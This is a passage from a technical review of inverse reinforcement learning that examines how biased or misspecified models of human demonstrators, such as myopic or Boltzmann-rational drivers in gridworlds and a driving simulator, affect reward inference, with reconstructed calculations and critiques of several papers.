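An assumed planner can be wrong about more than the horizon. A more ambitious approach is to learn the whole planner from behaviour, which would capture biases that nobody has described. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*.

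An observer can't infer both the planner and the reward from behaviour alone. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner might ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. Requiring the same planner to explain many tasks rules out some combinations of planner and reward, but it can't distinguish a demonstrator who maximises a reward from one who minimises its negative. A machine that confused the two would pursue the opposite of what the demonstrator wants. Shah and colleagues therefore assume either that the observer knows the rewards for some of the tasks, or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

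Their learned planner is a value iteration network, which takes a map of the walls and rewards as input and outputs a probability for each action in each cell. Each layer imitates a sweep of value iteration by combining the values of nearby cells and then taking the maximum over actions. Training sets the weights used to combine the values, so the network can learn a demonstrator's mistaken beliefs about how likely they are to slip. To get a point estimate of the reward, the observer keeps the trained network fixed and adjusts the reward map by gradient descent until the network's output matches the observed policy.

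The two assumptions lead to two algorithms:

- **Algorithm 1 (some known rewards):** train the network on tasks where the reward is known, then use it to infer the rewards of the other tasks.
- **Algorithm 2 (no known rewards):** train the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, infer initial rewards from the demonstrations, then adjust the network and the rewards together.

Shah and colleagues tested their algorithms on random 14×14 gridworlds with seven rewarding or penalised cells. They simulated six demonstrators: an optimal one, a myopic one, two hyperbolic discounters (one who anticipates giving in to temptation and one who doesn't), and two who over- or underestimate how reliably their moves succeed. Each also had a noisy version with Boltzmann choices, for twelve in all. The observer received 8,000 demonstrations, each a complete policy for one grid. Algorithm 1 trained the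 network on 7,000 of them, with their rewards, and inferred the rewards of the remaining 1,000. The score is the share of the maximum true reward that a machine earns by planning optimally for the inferred reward.

To measure how much performance is lost by using a network, they also inferred rewards through a smoothed version of exact value iteration. For the optimal demonstrator, these rewards earned 98.1% of the maximum, compared with 86.9% for Algorithm 1 and 86.2% for Algorithm 2. (In the paper's appendix, 86.2% is the score for a variant that alternates between adjusting the network and the rewards, while Algorithm 2 as described scores 88.5%.) The algorithms may score lower because the network has only ten iterations. If each iteration carries values one cell further, the network plans only about ten steps ahead, while walking from corner to corner takes at least 26.

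Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a network dwarfs the benefit of learning the demonstrator's biases. Their full results, in the appendix, give a different picture. Here are the scores as percentages, with averages over the six noise-free demonstrators, the six noisy ones and all twelve:

| Planner used in the inference | Optimal | Boltzmann | Noise-free average | Noisy average | Average of all |
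|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, assumes optimality | 98.1 | 8.7 | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |
| Network trained on an optimal agent | 87.3 | 8.5 | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network trained on a Boltzmann agent | 73.9 | 90.7 | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Algorithm 1 | 86.9 | 91.4 | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Algorithm 2 | 88.5 | 91.3 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |

Averaged over all the demonstrators, Algorithm 1 beats the exact planner by almost 18 points. The exact planner fails when the demonstrator is noisy, and scores only 8.7% on the Boltzmann-rational one. The network trained on an optimal agent fails in almost the same way, so the cause must be the assumption of optimality, an extreme case of overestimating β, rather than the method of computation. In these experiments, replacing the exact planner with a network lowered the score by about 9 points on the noise-free demonstrators, but using the wrong noise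 model lowered it far more on the noisy ones. An approximate planner can therefore outperform an exact one when it uses a better model of the demonstrator.

Shah and colleagues left an exact planner that assumes Boltzmann noise out of their comparison. It might have beaten both algorithms on most of the noisy demonstrators, without needing 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards. The overall average also depends on their choice to make half of the demonstrators noisy. For each of the six noise-free demonstrators, including the biased ones, the exact planner they did test scored higher than both learned planners.

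The biases did so little harm partly because of how the inferred rewards were scored. As Shah and colleagues note, a machine can earn nearly the maximum by finding the best cell and staying there, so an inferred reward can be wrong almost everywhere else and still score well. Log loss would penalise such errors. Learning the bias mattered more when the demonstrators were noisy. For noisy hyperbolic discounters of either type, Algorithm 1 scored about 99%, while the network trained on a Boltzmann agent scored 77% or less.

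The appendix also reports how well each combination of planner and reward predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved. For the optimal demonstrator, the most accurate method was a version of Algorithm 2 that skipped the initial training on an optimal agent. It predicted 72.4% of the actions correctly, but its inferred rewards earned 2.6% of the maximum. The exact planner predicted 25.7% of the actions, and its rewards earned 98.1%. Part of the gap arises because several actions are often equally good, which makes it hard to predict which one the demonstrator will take. Also, without the initial training, nothing forces the network to represent the demonstrator's goals in the reward map, so it can predict actions well even when the map contains almost no information about those goals.

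## Testing the small-environment findings in a driving simulator

Ten-state MDPs and a 5×5 grid allow exact inference, but inferring rewards in them has no practical use. Chan and colleagues therefore repeated part of their comparison in a driving simulator to find out "whether this result will matter in practice". Exact planning and exact inference are impossible there, so they generated the demonstrations with model predictive control (MPC) and used two approximate methods to infer the reward. Of the eight biases, they tested only myopia, in the form of a short planning horizon.

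The driving environment comes from Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues' 2016 paper, *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. They studied how an autonomous car can influence human drivers, for example by merging in front of them to slow them down. They modelled the human driver as an optimal planner with a learned reward function.

### The merging task

The simulated car is a point mass with a position (x, y), a heading ψ and a speed v. The driver controls the steering u₁ and the acceleration u₂, and friction α slows the car down:

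$$\dot x=v\cos\psi,\qquad \dot y=v\sin\psi,\qquad \dot\psi=v\,u_1,\qquad \dot v=u_2-\alpha v$$

The simulator updates these values every 0.1 seconds. The driver wants to merge into the right lane while keeping to a speed of 1.2 in the simulator's own units. Two other cars are already in that lane and both drive at a constant 0.8, so a driver who merges between them has to slow down. The reward is a weighted sum of these features:

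- the squared difference between the car's speed and 1.2
- the squared distance to the middle of each lane
- the squared distance to the middle of the nearest lane
- a smooth penalty for getting close to another car

The simulated drivers planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, took the first step, then planned again. Chan and colleagues treat the seven-step driver as the rational one and the other two as myopic. The observer knew each driver's horizon, so the experiment tests Finding 1, that a biased demonstrator can reveal more than a rational one if the observer models the bias correctly.

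The Bayesian inference used four candidate rewards, which differed only in the weight on speed (0.5, 1, 2 or 4). The other method, CIOC, approximates the normalising constant from the slope and curvature of the reward at the demonstration, and gives a point estimate of the weights. The driver in this part of the experiment always had a speed weight of 1.

| Measure | Three-step driver | Five-step driver | Seven-step driver |
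|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (Bayesian) | 0.690 | 0.824 | 1.383 |
| Information gain (Bayesian) | 0.696 | 0.562 | 0.004 |
| Cosine similarity (CIOC) | 0.999 | 0.940 | 0.350 |
| Normalised return (CIOC) | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.856 |

With four equally likely rewards, the observer's log loss before seeing any driving is ln 4, or 1.386. Information gain is the reduction from that value. The observer learned almost nothing from the seven-step driver and much more from the myopic ones, which is consistent with Finding 1.

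### Two ways to score a point estimate

A point estimate has no useful log loss, so Chan and colleagues scored CIOC in two other ways. Cosine similarity compares the direction of the estimated weights θ̂ with that of the true weights θ:

$$\cos(\hat\theta,\theta)=\frac{\hat\theta\cdot\theta}{\lVert\hat\theta\rVert\,\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

It is 1 if the two sets of weights are proportional and 0 if they are perpendicular. It ignores the overall size of the weights, which makes sense here because doubling all of them doesn't change how an MPC driver behaves. The three scores correspond to angles of about 3, 20 and 70 degrees.

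Cosine similarity depends on the units of the features, which is one of its weaknesses. Suppose the true weights on speed and lane position are both 1, and an estimate gets the speed weight right but ignores lane position. Its cosine similarity is 0.71. Multiplying the lane feature's values by ten reduces its true weight to 0.1 for the same preference, and the same estimate then scores 0.995.

Normalised return measures how well a car drives with the estimated weights. The experimenter plans a trajectory using θ̂, adds up its true reward R, and computes

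$$\frac{R-R_0}{R^*-R_0}$$

where R* is the true reward of the optimal trajectory and R₀ is that of driving straight ahead at constant speed. A car that does as well as possible scores 1.

The two measures rank horizons 3 and 5 in opposite orders. The three-step driver gave the better weights, but the weights from the five-step driver led to better driving. This may mean little, since each score comes from one reward in one scenario and has no error bars. It is still odd that weights only 3 degrees from the truth lose 6% of the achievable improvement. A small change in the weights may have switched the planner to a different manoeuvre, or the planner used for scoring may drive imperfectly even with the true weights, as the five-step planners of Jain and colleagues did.

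At horizon 7 the contrast is larger. The estimated weights have a cosine similarity of only 0.350 with the true ones but still give 86% of the achievable improvement, so driving well in this scenario takes very little knowledge of the reward. If the road has three lanes, as it appears to in the simulator of Jain and colleagues, the reward has six weights, and about one in five randomly chosen directions would be closer to the true weights than the estimate is.

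### Four rewards and two manoeuvres

Chan and colleagues attribute the Bayesian results to the variety of the driving. When the reward puts enough weight on speed, the three-step and five-step drivers leave the road to overtake the car in front. In all other cases, including the seven-step driver under all four rewards, the driver merges between the two cars.

This explanation accounts for the log losses almost exactly. The following calculation is a reconstruction from the published numbers and does not appear in the paper. Suppose the observer can tell the two manoeuvres apart but can't distinguish rewards that lead to the same manoeuvre. If n of the four rewards lead to the observed manoeuvre, each of them has a posterior probability of 1/n, and the log loss is ln n. Averaging over the four rewards gives

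$$\text{expected log loss}=\sum_{\text{groups}}\frac{n}{4}\ln n$$

| Horizon | Assumed split of the four rewards | Calculated log loss | Published log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | two and two | ln 2 = 0.693 | 0.690 |
| 5 | one and three | ¾ ln 3 = 0.824 | 0.824 |
| 7 | no split | ln 4 = 1.386 | 1.383 |

The published values differ from the calculated ones by at most 0.003, so the observer learned almost everything from whether the driver merged or overtook, rather than from how the car did it. With only two manoeuvres, the information gain can't exceed ln 2. The three-step driver reached that maximum because the rewards happened to divide evenly between the two.

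How they divide depends on the candidate weights. Overtaking requires a high weight on speed, so the even split at horizon 3 means that the driver overtakes at weights of 2 and 4, and the threshold lies between 1 and 2. At horizon 5, the likeliest reading is that only the driver with a weight of 4 overtakes, which puts the threshold between 2 and 4. (A threshold between 0.5 and 1 would give the same log loss but wouldn't fit the trend.) A seven-step driver might also overtake at some weight above 4, which Chan and colleagues didn't test. Suppose that threshold is between 4 and 8. The expected log losses for different sets of candidates would then be:

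| Candidate speed weights | Horizon 3 | Horizon 5 | Horizon 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1, 2, 4 | 0.693 | 0.824 | 1.386 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 0.824 | 0.693 | 0.824 |
| 2, 4, 8, 16 | 1.386 | 0.824 | 0.693 |

Multiplying all the candidate weights by 4 would completely reverse the ranking. The seven-step threshold is hypothetical, but doubling the weights is enough to reverse the order of horizons 3 and 5. That comparison needs only the thresholds inferred from the published results. The experiment therefore shows that a myopic driver can be more informative for a particular set of rewards, but not that myopic drivers are more informative about preferences for speed in general.

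The result also depends entirely on the choice of manoeuvre, which the driver model used in this line of work may predict badly. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) tested a replication of Sadigh and colleagues' model on real traffic, and only 40% of the model's predictions showed the correct manoeuvre.

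### How the assumed noise affects the log loss

MPC drivers make no random errors, so they don't supply the choice probabilities that Bayes' rule needs. Chan and colleagues had to invent what they call a "fake" observation model. It treats the features f(ξ) of a demonstration as normally distributed around the features of the trajectory ξ*_θ that the planner produces for the reward θ:

$$P(\xi\mid\theta)\propto\exp\Bigl(-\tfrac12\bigl(f(\xi)-f(\xi^*_\theta)\bigr)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(f(\xi)-f(\xi^*_\theta)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

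The exponent printed in the paper lacks the minus sign. Without it, a demonstration would be more probable the less it resembled the planner's trajectory, and the total probability would be infinite. The omission is presumably a misprint, since the text describes the distribution as normal and the results make sense only with the minus sign.

The covariance Σ matters more because it sets how different two trajectories must be before the observer can distinguish them. Suppose two equally likely rewards lead to trajectories that differ in a single feature. If the difference is a tenth of the assumed standard deviation, one demonstration lowers the log loss only from 0.693 to 0.692. If the difference is ten times the standard deviation, the log loss falls nearly to zero.

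The seven-step driver behaves qualitatively the same for all four rewards, but the four trajectories almost certainly differ, because a greater weight on speed should change the acceleration at least slightly. An observer who knew the planner exactly and had a perfect recording could then identify the reward at any horizon. Exact inference would leave no entropy over the rewards, and all the log loss in the results would be approximation gap.

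Such tiny differences are unreliable because people don't control a car that precisely, whereas an observer can easily tell overtaking from merging. The experiment is best seen as a test of which drivers remain informative when the observer can see only large differences in behaviour. In the random MDPs and the grid, by contrast, the log loss measured the information in the demonstrations directly.

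### A rational driver who plans less than a second ahead

A fully rational driver would plan for the whole task. If each planning step is one simulation step, the seven-step driver plans only 0.7 seconds ahead and the three-step driver 0.3 seconds. Models of human drivers use much longer horizons. Kim, Jeong and colleagues allowed horizons of 2.4 to 4.8 seconds for people overtaking on a simulated highway. Ozkan and Ma (2022), in *Inverse Resource Rational Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Model*, allowed 2 to 4 seconds for a person following another car.

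Simulator studies also differ in what counts as a short horizon. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (2019) uses a five-step planner as its ground-truth human driver, while a five-step driver counts as myopic in the merging experiment. Jain and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the merging experiment, treat five steps as a short horizon for tasks that last 15 or 20. By that standard, a seven-step driver is also myopic, so the merging experiment compares three degrees of myopia and does not show how informative a driver with a long horizon would be.

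A short horizon can also discourage overtaking. The five-step planner of Jain and colleagues stayed behind a slower car because most of the benefit of overtaking lay beyond its horizon. In the merging task, the benefit apparently comes soon enough that even a three-step planner overtakes.

When the penalty comes before the rewards, a driver with a longer planning horizon can reveal more about the reward function. In the earlier example, a lane change gives a reward of −3 and then θ at every step of a 15-step road. Suppose θ is 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 and the driver makes no mistakes. A driver who plans to the end changes lanes if 15θ is more than 3, which is true for the two larger values, so the expected log loss is 0.693. A driver who plans only five steps ahead never changes lanes, because even 5 × 0.5 is less than 3, so watching this driver reveals nothing about θ and the log loss stays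 at 1.386.

Chan and colleagues argue that the mechanism in the driving test is the same one they saw in the grid, where the myopic demonstrator's route varied with the reward and the rational demonstrator's did not. They don't claim that every degree of every bias helps. They acknowledge that most of their results come from small environments, and they call for tests in more realistic ones and for algorithms that can account for many kinds of bias at scale.

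They suggest training people to act myopically when demonstrating a task to a robot, and say that studies with real people would be needed to find out how to use this. The idea is difficult to apply in the merging task, where the informative manoeuvre is to overtake by driving off the road. Such demonstrations would be safe only in a simulator, and the person would have to keep to a planning horizon that the observer knows.

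### What the CIOC results add

Chan and colleagues describe the CIOC results as similar to the Bayesian ones because the cosine similarity rises as the horizon gets shorter. But the variety of manoeuvres can't explain the CIOC results. The driver's speed weight was always 1, and according to the reconstruction, a driver with this weight merges at horizons 3 and 7, and probably at horizon 5 too. Even if one of the drivers had overtaken, CIOC couldn't have used this choice as evidence, because it ignores alternative manoeuvres.

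Two settings in the experiment were meant to help CIOC. The method normally assumes a Boltzmann-rational driver, who makes mistakes. Since the simulated drivers' plans were locally optimal, Chan and colleagues set β to 10,000. They also started the search for the best weights at the true weights to avoid getting stuck at a poor local optimum. An observer who doesn't know the reward can't do this, and Levine and Koltun themselves used an artificial feature to find a starting point.

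Starting at the truth makes the scores hard to interpret, because wherever the demonstration provides no evidence, a gradient-based search simply keeps the true values. The lane features offer a concrete example. If three lanes are evenly spaced at a distance d, with their middles at m₁, m₂ and m₃, then at any position x across the road

$$(x-m_1)^2-2(x-m_2)^2+(x-m_3)^2=2d^2$$

Adding 1, −2 and 1 to the three lane weights therefore changes the reward by a constant and has no effect on driving. This means that the amount of this combination in the true reward can't be inferred from data. A search that starts at the true weights already has the right amount, but one that starts elsewhere probably won't find it. This may partly explain the scores of 0.999 and 0.940.

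The score at horizon 7 is more revealing because the search began at the true weights and ended about 70 degrees away, so a poor starting point can't explain the error. Unless the optimiser malfunctioned, CIOC's formula gave the wrong weights a higher likelihood than the true ones.

This could happen because the seven-step driving is less informative. When several rewards explain a demonstration equally well, CIOC treats the one with the steepest peak as the most likely, and that one may be far from the true reward. A low score would then reflect real ambiguity, in line with Finding 1.

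The other possibility is a mismatch between CIOC and MPC. Each plan may be locally optimal, but the driver carries out only its first step, then makes a new plan that looks one step further ahead. By the seventh action, the driver is planning up to step 13. If the observer treats the seven executed actions as a single seven-step plan, they will look slightly suboptimal under the true reward. A three-step segment involves only two rounds of replanning, so the discrepancy is likely to be smaller.

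Setting β to 10,000 makes such discrepancies lower the likelihood sharply. For a single control whose reward falls by ½(u − m)² as it moves away from the best value m, a miss of 0.1 lowers the log likelihood by 50, compared with 0.005 when β = 1. The search can avoid this penalty by moving to wrong weights that make the executed actions look optimal. In that case, the low score at horizon 7 comes from the approximation and is not evidence of how informative the driver was.

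The published results can't separate these two explanations. Running CIOC on a whole optimised plan at each horizon, without replanning, would remove the mismatch and show how much of the difference remains. Starting the search from several random sets of weights would show how much the scores depend on the starting point.

### Assuming the wrong driver

Chan and colleagues also ran the driving simulator with an observer that wrongly assumes the driver is Boltzmann-rational. They report that, as in the random MDPs, the damage from this mistake was far larger than the differences between correctly modelled demonstrators. The text gives no figures for this result in the simulator and doesn't explain how the observer computed Boltzmann-rational driving in an environment where exact planning is impossible.

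A simple calculation shows how the harm could arise. Suppose the observer wrongly assumes a seven-step planner and looks at one feature, measured in standard deviations of the assumed noise. The observer expects drivers with speed weights of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 all to merge, so it predicts similar values of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A three-step driver with a weight of 2 overtakes instead, which gives a value of 100. All four predictions are far off, but 0.3 is slightly closer than the others. Under the normal distribution, this small difference gives odds of more than 20,000 to one in favour of a weight of 4 over the true weight of 2.

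The log loss for this driver is about 10. If the driver's weight is 4, the observer is right by luck and the log loss is close to zero. The three-step drivers with weights of 0.5 and 1 both merge, which should leave the posterior near the prior. Averaged over all four rewards, the log loss is about 3.2, compared with 1.386 for an observer who ignores the driving. Before trusting the posterior, an observer could guard against this by checking whether any candidate reward predicts the demonstration reasonably well.

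### Later tests with biased drivers

Researchers have since modelled biased drivers in greater detail, but their simulator studies don't compare how much different drivers reveal about a known reward.

The most ambitious simulations concern attention. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, assume that a driver notices only some of the objects on the road and plans as if the others didn't exist. The probability of attending to a set of objects C is proportional to

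$$\exp\bigl(V(C)-|C|+\textstyle\sum_i\lambda_i\,\phi_i(C)\bigr)$$

V(C) is the true expected reward of a driver who considers only the objects in C, and |C| is the number of these objects, which represents mental effort. Each φ counts the objects of one type or measures another property of the set, and its λ is a bias towards or against paying attention to that type or property.

Suppose noticing a patch of ice raises the expected reward by 5. Without a bias, the driver notices it 98% of the time, since 5 − 1 = 4 and 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.98. With λ = −10, this falls to 0.2%. If noticing a parked car raises the expected reward by 60, the driver notices it more than 99.9% of the time even with λ = −50. All values of λ from −50 to 50 then lead to nearly the same driving, so the observer can't tell them apart.

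Banerjee and colleagues found this pattern when they simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases on small grids with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. They estimated the biases for ice and cones well from 125 trajectories per driver, but the bias for parked cars, where a crash carries a penalty of 100 and ends the episode, was harder to estimate. As with rewards, behaviour reveals a bias only if the bias changes what the driver does.

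They also tried to explain a driver who often overlooks ice using standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the driver sees everything. The observer knew the true reward and could add a bonus for driving on ice between cones, adjust the discount factor and assume that the driver chose more randomly. The best fit was still poor. The real driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the fitted driver mostly avoided the second patch, drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

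This is further evidence that the wrong demonstrator model causes problems, but it doesn't directly test Finding 2, because Banerjee and colleagues measured how well the model reproduced the driving and didn't compare an inferred reward with a prior. They also allowed only a few changes to the reward. A reward that could vary freely with every state and action would have fitted the driving better, but it would have been even weaker evidence of what the driver wanted.

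The larger test used GPUDrive, a simulator that can replay real traffic scenes, with ten scenes from the self-driving company Waymo. A pre-trained neural network drove the car. To simulate limited attention, the researchers hid all but one of the other vehicles from the network, which avoids solving a separate planning problem for every set of objects. From 80 trajectories per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving, they reliably recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers.

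The inference used the same network that had generated the driving, so there was no planner error. It also treated the reward as known, and Banerjee and colleagues leave joint inference of rewards and biases to future work. Testing Finding 1 this way would require a network for each candidate reward, or a single network that takes the reward weights as an input. An experimenter could then vary the reward, hold the bias fixed, and measure how much the driving reveals about the reward.

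Ozkan and Ma studied one human driver, who followed another car in a driving simulator through nine scenarios, 30 times each. They divided the driving into 12-second segments and treated each segment as six 2-second plans, four 3-second plans or three 4-second plans. For each plan length, they adjusted the reward weights until the predicted features came close to the observed ones. They then chose the length that left the smallest difference as the planning horizon.

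The selected horizons varied between scenarios, which Ozkan and Ma interpret as evidence that the driver's mental resources change over time. But in the segment they show in detail, all three horizons could reproduce the driver's speed closely, so the choice between them may depend on small differences in fit that have little to do with how far ahead the person was planning. On held-out drives, the typical speed error was 1.28 metres per second. Ozkan and Ma don't compare this with the error from a fixed horizon, so it isn't clear that a varying one improved the predictions.

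The highway experiment of Kim, Jeong and colleagues has a similar problem. Their method infers how much a driver's planning depth changes when a vehicle is close ahead. This change correlated with the drivers' self-reported impulsivity (0.42 after adjusting for their scores in the task), which suggests that the method detects a real difference between drivers. But repeated training runs on the same data gave inconsistent estimates of the change, with reliability scores of only 0.17 to 0.28. The correlation used estimates averaged over three runs.

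In the merging experiment, the observer was told the driver's horizon. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu argue that it is more natural to learn the reward and the horizon together. The observer must then use some of the information in a myopic driver's behaviour to identify the horizon. For example, an observer who sees the merging car overtake can't tell whether the driver cares a lot about speed or has a very short horizon. If horizons of 3, 5 and 7 are equally likely, the reconstructed thresholds give an expected log loss of about 1.14 for the speed weight, compared with an average of 0.97 when the observer knows the horizon. Watching the driving still improves on the prior, but only by about 60% as much as when the horizon is known.

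### Which findings were tested in driving

| Finding from small environments | Tested in the driving simulator? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A correctly modelled bias can make a demonstrator more informative | Yes, but only for short planning horizons | The log loss was lower at horizons 3 and 5 than at 7, in one scenario with four speed weights |
| 2. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann-rationality can be worse than keeping the prior | Partly | The wrong assumption greatly harmed inference, but the text doesn't compare the result with the prior |
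| 3. Knowing the right type of bias is often enough | No | An observer with the correct type of model also knew the exact horizon |
| 4. A demonstrator who is still learning can reveal more than an expert | No | Every driver used a fixed planner |

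## Errors in the demonstrator model: continuous control, human data and real roads

In the random MDPs and the driving simulator, an observer who assumed the wrong kind of demonstrator learned much less about the reward, and in some of the MDPs would have done better to keep the prior. Every model of a person is wrong to some degree, so it matters how quickly the inferred reward becomes less accurate as the model's errors grow. Theorists have reached apparently opposite conclusions about this. Researchers can't settle the question directly in the largest applications, because nobody knows the true reward.

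### When a small error stays small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether limiting the error in the demonstrator model also limits the error in the inferred reward. Their observer's point estimate θ̃ is the set of reward parameters that makes the demonstrations most probable under an assumed policy π̃. The demonstrator follows a different policy π\*, with true parameters θ\*. Hong and colleagues measure the model's error by the KL divergence from the demonstrator's action probabilities to the assumed ones, and the reward error by the squared distance between θ̃ and θ\*.

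They begin with bad news. If actions are continuous, then for any assumed model and any set of demonstrations there is a demonstrator whose policy is as close to the model as you like, but whose true parameters are at least half the width of the parameter range away from the estimate. (The paper states a larger error, which is impossible if the estimate lies in the middle of the range.)

The proof adds a narrow spike to the demonstrator's probabilities at the observed actions. In the paper's example, an action is a number between 0 and 1. People with θ near 0 prefer low numbers, and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones. One demonstrator has θ near 0 but is unusually drawn to the exact action 1. The observer sees only that action and infers that θ is near 1.

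This demonstrator is very unlikely to produce such data. If the assumed density is about 1 everywhere and the spike has a density of 100 and a width of 0.0001, the KL divergence is 0.036, and the demonstrator acts inside the spike only 1% of the time. The chance that five observations in a row all fall there is one in ten billion. Hong and colleagues consider the construction unlikely to matter in practice.

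Their main result rules out such spikes by assuming strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\bigr)\bigr]$$

where the average on the right is over the states the demonstrator visits. One step of the published proof isn't valid in general, because it treats the demonstrator's actual choices as if they came from the policy for θ̃. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound:

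1. The estimate θ̃ maximises the average log probability of the demonstrator's actions under the assumed model.
2. At θ\*, this average falls short of the best that any set of action probabilities could achieve by exactly the KL divergence. It therefore falls short of its value at θ̃ by at most that much.
3. Because of the curvature, moving a distance D away from the maximum lowers the average by at least cD²/2. So cD²/2 is at most the KL divergence, which is the bound.

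### What determines the constant

The size of c matters as much as the divergence. In the one-state problem from the start, action 1 gives a reward of θ, action 2 gives 0 and β = 1. The curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of action 1. This is 0.25 at θ = 0 but shrinks towards zero as θ grows in either direction, so even this simple model is strongly log-concave only if θ has a limited range. The factor 2/c is 19 for θ between −2 and 2, and 113 for θ between −4 and 4.

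| True θ | Chance of action 1 in the model | Demonstrator's actual choices | KL divergence | Inferred θ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 80% | 0.013 | 1.39 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.5% | 0.007 | 5.29 | 1.67 |

The second demonstrator is closer to the model, but the squared error is eleven times as large. So in this problem, a demonstrator who almost never makes mistakes reveals little about θ and also makes the observer's estimate more sensitive to errors in the model.

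Strong log-concavity fails if an action becomes less attractive as θ rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give an example on a 3×3 grid where going up is best if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Seeing the demonstrator go up is consistent with both ranges, so a small error in the model could move the estimate from one to the other.

A more realistic model of the person can still give a worse reward estimate, which is consistent with the theorem. Suppose a person feels θ as 1.5 times its size but also has a habit of choosing action 2 that is as strong as a reward of 0.5. At θ = 1 the two biases cancel, so an observer who ignores both infers θ correctly. An observer who accounts only for the exaggeration infers 0.67. This observer's model is worse by the theorem's measure, because its predictions for the true reward are further from the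 person's choices.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for two biases, but these bounds are very loose. With five actions, rewards up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500. In their gridworld the unknown parameter lies between 1 and 4, so its squared error can't exceed 9 under any model. The experiments are better evidence than these bounds that modest biases cause modest errors.

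### From a grid to ten people

| Environment | Unknown parameter | Assumed demonstrator | Actual demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×4 grid, three layouts | Reward at the goal | Boltzmann-rational | Underestimates slipping, or is myopic |
| Lunar Lander with continuous controls | Position of the landing pad | Near-optimal network | Misjudges the engine's power, or is only partly trained |
| Lunar Lander with a few discrete controls | Position of the landing pad | Mixture of a near-optimal network and a human-like one | Network trained to copy ten people |

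On the grid, the demonstrator can settle for a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a longer, more dangerous route to a goal worth 3. Hong and colleagues computed the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, so there was no sampling error. In Lunar Lander, they used 10,000 observations at a time. In both environments, small divergences came with small reward errors, and the errors grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

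The ten people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to copy these people's pooled flights, then gradually changed the observer's model from the near-optimal network into this copy. The reward error fell as the model got closer to the copy.

This result is encouraging, but the experiment's design partly guarantees it. The observer's model ends up identical to the demonstrator, so the model error must fall to zero, and mixing in more of the correct answer is the smoothest way to get there. Real improvements in psychology might fix one bias and leave another in place. The demonstrator was also a single averaged copy of ten people, who may each have made different mistakes.

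Each experiment infers one number, and Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify it if the model were right. But driving rewards have several weights, and the data may give no information about some combinations of them. In the merging task, adding 1, −2 and 1 to the three lane weights has no effect on driving. The likelihood is flat in that direction, so c is zero and the bound is infinite.

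The results are compatible with the severe harm that Chan and colleagues found, because the model errors in that study were large. If a myopic demonstrator always takes a step that the observer's model assigns probability 0.00005, the divergence in that state is about 10, and the theorem then allows a very large reward error.

### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) study which mistakes in the demonstrator model still lead to an acceptable reward. They assume that the observer sees the demonstrator's whole policy, and they allow any reward function. By their weaker standard, the inferred reward should have the same optimal policies as the true one. By their stricter standard, it should rank all policies in the same order.

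| Assumed demonstrator | Mistakes that leave the optimal policies right | Mistakes that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the demonstrator tries every action and chooses the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Entropy-regularised | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on unpredictability |

For example, suppose three actions have Q-values of 3, 2 and 0, and a person chooses them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. A Boltzmann observer correctly identifies the best action but wrongly concludes that the third is better than the second. The myopic demonstrator who walks to the nearer goal doesn't meet even the looser standard, because the best action isn't the one they choose most often.

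A reward function that is free to change its scale can absorb an error in β, which is why a wrong β can be tolerated in some cases despite the finding that overestimating β is dangerous. If the person in the one-state problem has θ = 2 and β = 1, they choose action 1 88% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 5 infers θ = 0.4, which is five times too small but ranks the actions correctly. If the only candidates are 0, 1 and 2, the observer can't infer 0.4, and with unlimited data becomes certain that θ = 1. Ghosal and colleagues likewise gave all 1,000 of their candidate rewards the same overall size, which rules out any change of scale.

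### Measuring the distance between rewards

A yes-or-no standard can't distinguish a slight error from a disaster. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore use a distance called STARC, which takes three steps:

1. Consider all the rewards that differ from the given one only by potential shaping or S′-redistribution, neither of which changes the ranking of policies. Pick the smallest, meaning the one whose squared values have the lowest sum.
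2. Divide it by its length, since multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the ranking either.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite order. In a problem with one state and three actions, the first step just subtracts the average reward. This makes it easy to compare STARC with the squared distance that Hong and colleagues use:

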